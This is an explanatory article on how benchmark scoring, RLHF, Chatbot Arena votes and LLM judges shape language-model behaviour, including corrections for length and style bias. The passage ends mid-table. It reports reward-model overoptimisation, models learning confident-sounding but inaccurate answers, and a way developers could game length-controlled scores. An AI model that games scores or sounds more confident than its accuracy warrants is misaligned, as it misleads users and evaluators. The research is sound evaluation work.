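# How benchmark design shapes the behaviour of language models, and how benchmarks are refined to match human preferences

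## What a benchmark measures and how its scores come to shape models

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Two benchmarks that come up often are MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics word problems.

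Benchmarks measure models and also influence how developers build them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus calls benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses of the word. Developers choose data, methods and releases partly by score, so traits that a scoring rule favours, such as long answers or confident guesses, tend to become more common in models, whether or not anyone wanted them.

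### The four design choices

A benchmark's designer must choose the items (the individual questions or tasks), the harness (the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the model), the scoring rule (how many points a correct, wrong, partial or withheld answer earns), and the aggregation method (how the points are combined into one number). Changing any one of these can reverse the ranking of two models.

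A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on AIME problems alone would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Suppose model A finds the right approach more often than model B, but B is reliable at long multiplication and A is not. A would score higher on AIME problems but may well score lower on the same problems with larger numbers.

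The harness matters most for agents, which are systems in which a model takes many steps with tools, such as editing files and running code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under another harness, Claude Code. It also cites a case in which adding one search tool, with everything else identical, reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

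The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a benchmark, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. If only correct answers count, A wins by 60 to 55. If each error also subtracts a point, B wins by 40 to 20.

Aggregation is the least visible of the four. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, points out that adding weak models to a benchmark made of several tasks can change the order at the top. This can happen when the final score is an average of ranks. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If two weak models are then added that trail both on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third, A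 drops to fourth on that task. Its average rank becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67, which puts B in the lead.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

The study of benchmarks borrows vocabulary from psychologists, who have long had to ask what scores mean on tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In the scheme that Bean and colleagues use, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which it tests with short word problems and scores by exact match with a stored answer. Its construct validity depends on how well the problems and the scoring capture that reasoning. Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict performance in real use.

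A medical exam might measure medical knowledge quite accurately and still be a poor guide to how well someone would work in a clinic. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) cite a similar finding that models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with their clinical performance.

Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

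A benchmark can still put models in the right order even if its scores are a poor absolute measure. Hardt observes that in image recognition, where benchmarks drove a decade of progress, accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another but rankings mostly did. Researchers built a deliberately messy dataset that matched the ImageNet benchmark only in size, trained the main model designs of that era on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Hardt doubts that this holds for language models, partly because of the aggregation problem above and partly because evaluators no longer know or control what the models trained on.

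### How a score gets into a model

Benchmarks shape models most directly through training data. Developers routinely filter web text, train a model on the result, look at benchmark scores and adjust the filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study with authors from Apple, turns this implicit loop into an explicit method, which scores web documents by their similarity to example questions from the training portions of benchmarks and keeps the closest matches. Across more than 500 trained models, this selection matched a strong existing filter with less than half the computing power and improved results on nine of ten tasks. Models trained on data selected to match the standard benchmarks did worse on broader abilities. When the researchers selected data to match 39 other, more varied benchmarks, the models stayed competitive on the original ten,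 which suggests that the narrowness comes more from the choice of benchmarks than from matching data to benchmarks.

A developer can also train a model directly on tasks that resemble the test. Unlike training on leaked questions, this teaches the model the format and the kind of problem without needing the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same relevant training before testing, no significant difference remained. They then took only the older models, gave this training to one group but not the other, and reproduced a gap of similar size. Because the training data of most recent models is secret, this second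 experiment is needed to make a convincing case that training on the test task explains the newer models' lead.

Choosing between models by their benchmark scores shapes behaviour even when nothing resembling the benchmark enters the training data. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tries out competing methods. Keeping the copy with the best score also keeps its habits. If guessing raises scores and some versions guess more than others, selection favours the versions that guess more, even if nobody taught them to.

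Companies also use benchmark scores to release and market their models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all highlighted MMLU and GSM8K results for the models they released in 2023 and 2024, and according to Hardt, chief executives now quote MMLU figures to shareholders. This attention gives everyone who works on a model a reason to raise its scores.

Human preferences enter training separately, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a pairwise preference. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. (A variant that skips this last step, best-of-n, generates n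 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.) The reward model is in effect a scoring rule used during training, so its mistakes carry over into the language model's behaviour.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about all of these routes is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, two of which matter most for benchmarks.

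Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Write the measure as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the real goal. Whoever picks the highest $M$ picks partly for high $G$ and partly for luck. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, the expected value of the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mu + (m - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

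where $\mu$ is the average. Suppose real ability and luck vary equally across a set of checkpoints. A checkpoint that scores two points above average is then, on expectation, only one point better. This is disappointing but fairly harmless: the top scorer is still the best bet.

In extremal Goodhart, which is worse, the measure tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the model beyond that range, where the relationship no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the data the reward model learned from, it may learn that longer is better without limit, and training will then produce answers of a length that nobody wants. They add that they had seen this happen in other experiments.

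Their main experiment measured the damage. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the small ones while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

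$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things such as the size of the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$; beyond that point, more optimisation makes the answers worse by the gold standard.

Under the formula for regressional Goodhart, the goal always rises with the measure, so noise in which very large errors are rare cannot produce this shape. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal form. The inference is reasonable, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise alone can produce a fall if very large errors are common enough. Among the top scorers, a higher measure then goes with a lower goal. The experiment also leaves out human error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition,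 whereas a person may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

### Two kinds of alignment with human preferences

"Alignment with human preferences" can mean that a model behaves as people want or that a benchmark ranks models as people do. Either can hold without the other. For example, a benchmark could reproduce voters' choices perfectly and still rank a flattering model first because the voters did. Gutierrez and colleagues introduced the term "benchmark alignment" for adjusting a benchmark, for instance by giving some items more weight, until its ranking of models matches a given set of preferences.

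"People's ranking" also averages over users who disagree. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes the usual leaderboards for assuming that all users want the same thing. If 60% of users always prefer model A and 40% always prefer model B, A ranks first even though it is the wrong choice for 40% of users.

Turning votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, usually the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every language model a single strength score and assumes that only the difference between two scores decides how likely each is to win. On the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess,

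$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%, so A still loses more than one comparison in three. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to the paper, the team replaced its earlier Elo scores with Bradley–Terry ratings because these are better for statistical estimation. A single strength score cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

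To check a benchmark against such a ranking, researchers mostly use two measures. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of all pairs of models that the benchmark puts in the right order; coin-flipping would get 50%. Spearman correlation looks at how far each model sits from its proper place. With $d$ now standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, and $n$ for the number of models, it is

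$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

if there are no ties. It runs from 1 for identical rankings, through about 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exact reversal. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D, which makes six pairs:

| Benchmark's order | Pairs in the right order | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.8 |
| B, A, D, C | 4 of 6 | 67% | 0.6 |
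| B, C, A, D | 4 of 6 | 67% | 0.4 |

The last two orders get the same number of pairs wrong, but Spearman correlation penalises B, C, A, D more heavily. It squares each model's distance from its correct place, and this order puts the best model two places too low. Both measures penalise swapping A with B and swapping C with D equally, although someone who wants to pick one model cares mostly about A and B.

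## 2020–2023: From answer keys to human votes and model judges

In 2020, most benchmarks for language models relied on an answer key. MMLU, released that year, stores the correct option for each question, and a program checks whether the model picked it. Translations and summaries have no single correct version, so researchers usually scored them with BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a human-written reference.

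Both kinds of scoring are cheap and easy to repeat, but overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the reference is "The meeting has moved to Friday", the wrong answer "The meeting has moved to Monday" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "It's on Friday now" shares only one.

Answer keys avoid that problem, but they work only for questions with short answers that a program can check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what such questions miss. The researchers asked two models an MMLU question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds. One was LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with no training in conversation, and the other was Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B that the researchers had trained further on chatbot dialogues. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases, so they earned the same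 MMLU score on the question. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Vicuna described effects on interest rates, prices and jobs, while all three of LLaMA's examples amounted to "increasing the money supply".

### InstructGPT: when preferences and benchmarks disagree

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it was trained only to continue text. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow the instructions in a prompt.

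OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise preferences. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model for RLHF. The reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to answers instead of models.

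The main evaluation also used preferences. Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. With both models at full size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples meant to make it follow instructions.

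To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the people who then judged it, the researchers hired a separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The gains also went beyond tone. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

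The same training, however, lowered scores on four public benchmarks. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the fourth tests French-to-English translation. A developer who chose between the models using only these benchmarks would have kept GPT-3. The researchers recovered most of the losses by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. HellaSwag scores then rose above GPT-3's, but scores on the other three stayed below.

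Ouyang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tasks each measure covers. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. As a check, the researchers trained separate versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public benchmark-style tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

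The labellers' preferences were still not a neutral standard. Most labellers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they followed instructions that OpenAI had written. Those instructions probably affected how the model answered. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

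### The Arena: votes from the public

Forty contractors working for one company cannot stand in for everyone who uses a chatbot. Chatbot Arena, which opened in spring 2023, let anyone vote. Its founders belonged to LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between researchers at five universities, among them Berkeley and Stanford. The site later took the name LMArena and has been simply Arena since January 2026. A vote works as follows:

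1. A visitor types a prompt. The site sets no topic and suggests no questions.
2. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, and then clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
4. Only now does the site reveal the models' names. A filter discards conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer, since those votes may not have been blind.
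5. A program fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the accumulated votes and updates the public ranking.

Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare two answers rather than mark each out of ten, because a large crowd cannot share a consistent grading scale. One person may give an answer seven and another may give it five, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Blind voting also prevents a model's reputation from influencing the votes, an advantage that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses.

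In its original design, Arena showed closely matched models together more often, because their order takes the most votes to settle. To keep this from distorting the ratings, the program divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so if one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. To account for uncertainty, a model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Three models at 1200, 1195 and 1170, each with a margin of 10 points either way, would rank first, first and third. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and the site now draws public models roughly evenly, with extra weight for new and leading ones.

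The founders asked the public rather than experts partly for a practical reason. Co-founder Ion Stoica had asked experts to grade answers, but almost all of them said they had no time, according to a ZDNet Korea article that was drafted with AI tools and summarises a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester. His fellow founder Anastasios Angelopoulos also favoured the public on principle, saying that people without a doctorate can have opinions worth counting and that experts should not be the final judges of everything.

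By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) analyses a later public release, which has 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and 126 language labels. Voters are not a representative sample of the general public, since they choose to take part. ZDNet Korea reports that the founders expected mostly enthusiasts and researchers. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on one question and one pair of answers, and faults that only show in long conversations hardly affect the ratings.

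The case for this design is still strong. A fixed test set can leak into training data, whereas visitors keep writing new prompts and there is no answer key to leak. Visitors can also vote on a poem, a travel plan or a piece of advice, for which nobody could write a key. They ask questions they want to ask, which a benchmark designer can only try to imitate. Chiang and colleagues also report that crowd votes agree well with those of expert raters.

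People who vote between two chatbot replies may not know which one is correct. Someone who asks how a tax rule works usually doesn't already know, so unless they look it up, they have to judge the replies by how convincing they sound.

### Language models as judges

Human votes are expensive and slow to collect, so a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in an afternoon cannot wait for thousands of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether a strong model could judge answers in place of human voters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

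Six models answered all the questions, from the untuned LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 also served as the judge. It received a question with two answers, wrote a short explanation and named a winner or a tie. To allow for any effect of order, the researchers ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and counted a win only if GPT-4 picked the same answer both times. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the same answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The study defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn the results were:

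| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear verdicts only | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The top row became the standard argument for LLM judges because it shows that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the row makes GPT-4 look somewhat better than it is, because it excludes ties, and the researchers counted a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers. More than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans are excluded, either for this reason or as ordinary ties.

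Agreement also depended heavily on the difference in strength between the two models. It approached 100% when one was much stronger and fell to about 70% when they were close. Many of the comparisons were easy because the pool included both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. Developers choosing between two versions of their own model are comparing models of similar strength, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

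When a person disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but it could equally be a sign that GPT-4 writes persuasive explanations. Telling the two apart would require an independent check on who was right.

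The study also made the first systematic measurements of how LLM judges go wrong. To test for position bias, it used GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, to answer each question twice, then had each judge compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since even a person might struggle to tell such similar answers apart. Judging each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie deals with the problem fairly well, but doubles the number of judgements.

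Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. The study's standard comparison prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, so an instruction alone is evidently a weak defence. The researchers proposed no other remedy for this bias.

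Their evidence on self-preference was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. A clean test would need the same content in two models' styles at equal quality, which is difficult to produce.

Perhaps the most surprising weakness was in mathematics. When GPT-4 worked alone on a question about the total price of some books, it found the right answer, $280. But when it judged two wrong answers to the same question, $115 and $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295 and declared the second answer correct. In 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then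 received its own solution as a reference, something like an answer key.

Later work has not closed the matter: *FairJudge* (2026) is a recent attempt to build a less biased and more consistent judge.

### Style without accuracy

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim. The team trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They then had 71 crowd workers compare the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The workers judged about 70% of the imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

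The imitation training did not, however, raise scores on tests with answer keys. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models also failed to improve on MMLU or on HumanEval, a programming test.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% for both the imitation model and ChatGPT. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a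 summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

The raters were partly right. The original LLaMA often ignored instructions, while the imitations stayed on task, and Natural Questions does not measure that improvement. The drop on that benchmark may also come partly from format, because it counts only exact matches and the imitations had been trained to chat. But neither point explains why raters scored the imitations level with ChatGPT when they had so much less factual knowledge. The researchers had even removed programming prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd's, so a model judge would not have caught the problem.

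A result from MT-Bench fits this account. When Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score, graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

Imitation training changes many things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to isolate it in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated 900 answers for quality from 1 to 5, and a different group marked the errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating what the user's own text said, lowered them much less.

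In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by instructing the model to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or assertively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. Crowd workers, who never saw the instruction, marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Raters noted a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
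|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate, but by the researchers' count they were the least accurate. The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so either many did not or they looked up only what already seemed doubtful.

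Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes and may explain why they had fewer errors. But length does not explain why the raters noted fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the ordinary ones when the researchers found more.

If reward models learn from ratings like these, RLHF should make models sound more confident than their accuracy warrants. The evidence for this step was weaker. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may simply tend to sound confident. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B. Command had also learned from preference scores, but not through RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the researchers worked at Cohere,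 which makes Command. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

Length, like tone, was a surface feature associated with higher ratings. Raters preferred longer answers, up to the length at which the answers began to repeat themselves.

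## 2024: Correcting scores for length and formatting

Studies in 2023 found that people and model judges both preferred longer answers. By 2024 this was a problem for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that many developers of open models used to compare their chatbots with the best commercial ones. The easiest way to move up its leaderboard was to make answers longer. Researchers responded by using regression to estimate how much length and formatting contribute to a win, then removing that contribution from the score.

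### How AlpacaEval rewarded length

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, presented in random order, by giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

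The benchmark's developers had randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because human raters showed a similar preference for long answers. That was reasonable for an internal tool, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could gain far more from length than they would have with human raters. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this gain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information.

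| Model | Concise | Ordinary prompt | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

The same model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored nearly three times as high with the verbose prompt as with the concise one. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about the same under ordinary prompts, so if only one developer had asked its model for more detail, that model would have scored well ahead.

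Models trained on preference data had probably also learned to write longer answers without being prompted to. In March 2024, a model that Snorkel had built on the open model Mistral scored 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers almost twice as long. Snorkel's model also used best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picked the best of 16 answers. If the reward model favoured length, this step would have made the chosen answers longer still.

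### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. This cannot be observed directly, so they fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and used it to predict the win rate at equal length. Simply dividing the score by answer length would have penalised models for long answers that deserved to win.

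The model uses the logistic function, $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\sigma}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

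The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is the size of the length effect for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the first standard deviation of extra length counts for 0.76 and the second adds only 0.20. The last term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some instructions harder than others. The procedure has four steps:

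1. Collect the judge's verdicts for every model on the leaderboard, which in 2024 meant more than 120 models with 805 verdicts each.
2. Estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction from all the models together.
3. Fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that a newcomer to the leaderboard does not change anyone else's score.
4. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the predictions.

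In a made-up example that ignores the instruction term, a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$, but its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_m=0.8$. The length term is then $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$, so the sum is 0.21 and the model wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the corrected win rate is 40%.

On the real leaderboard, the correction raised Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4% and lowered Snorkel's model from 34.9% to 30.0%, which reversed their order. Commercial models generally rose, since many wrote shorter answers, and open models trained with RLHF fell the most. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% under the concise prompt to 51.6% under the verbose one. Across the models tested, the typical variation between the three prompts, relative to the average score, fell from about 25% to 10%.

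Correcting for length also raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The increase just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), though a starting correlation of 0.94 left little room for improvement. High correlations are also easier to reach on a broad mix of models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 for the same length-controlled benchmark on 20 leading models in April 2024.

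Developers can exploit this kind of correction in a new way. A developer could cut all of a model's answers down to a few characters, except the ones that are very good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute nearly all the losses to short length and predict an excellent score at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. The manipulated score dropped to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate, although the trick would be obvious to anyone who read the answers.

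### Style control on Arena

Arena's scores, which come from human votes, had the same problem. By the summer of 2024, users were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published that August, adapted the AlpacaEval correction to votes, adjusting for length and three kinds of markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists).

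Style control takes the Bradley–Terry formula and adds a term for each style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models, $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and the $\gamma$ values measure how much each difference moves the vote. LMSYS measures length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. To get $z_1$, it divides the difference in length by the total length of both answers and then normalises the result. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a raw value of $20/60 = 0.33$, whereas 520 against 500, a gap few readers would notice, gives only 0.02.

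A computer fits strengths and style effects together. LMSYS ran the regression three ways:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists. The formatting effects look larger when the regression omits length, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so the formatting terms absorb part of the length effect.

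If two equally strong models, A and B, differ only in that A's answers are always one normalised unit longer (one standard deviation under the usual normalisation), the strengths cancel and the formatting terms are zero. A's chance of winning is then $\text{logistic}(0.249)$, or 56%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings have no length term, so A's extra wins raise its rating as if it were stronger. One unit of $\beta$ equals $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ points on Arena's scale, so A leads by $0.249 \times 174$, or about 43 points. With style control, the length term accounts for the extra wins and the two models get the same rating.

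The votes between A and B alone could not show this. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, a 43-point lead and a pure length effect would predict the same results. The regression can separate the two only because it uses one length effect for all models, and because in real votes the length gap between any two models varies from prompt to prompt.

The new ratings changed the leaderboard noticeably:

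| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
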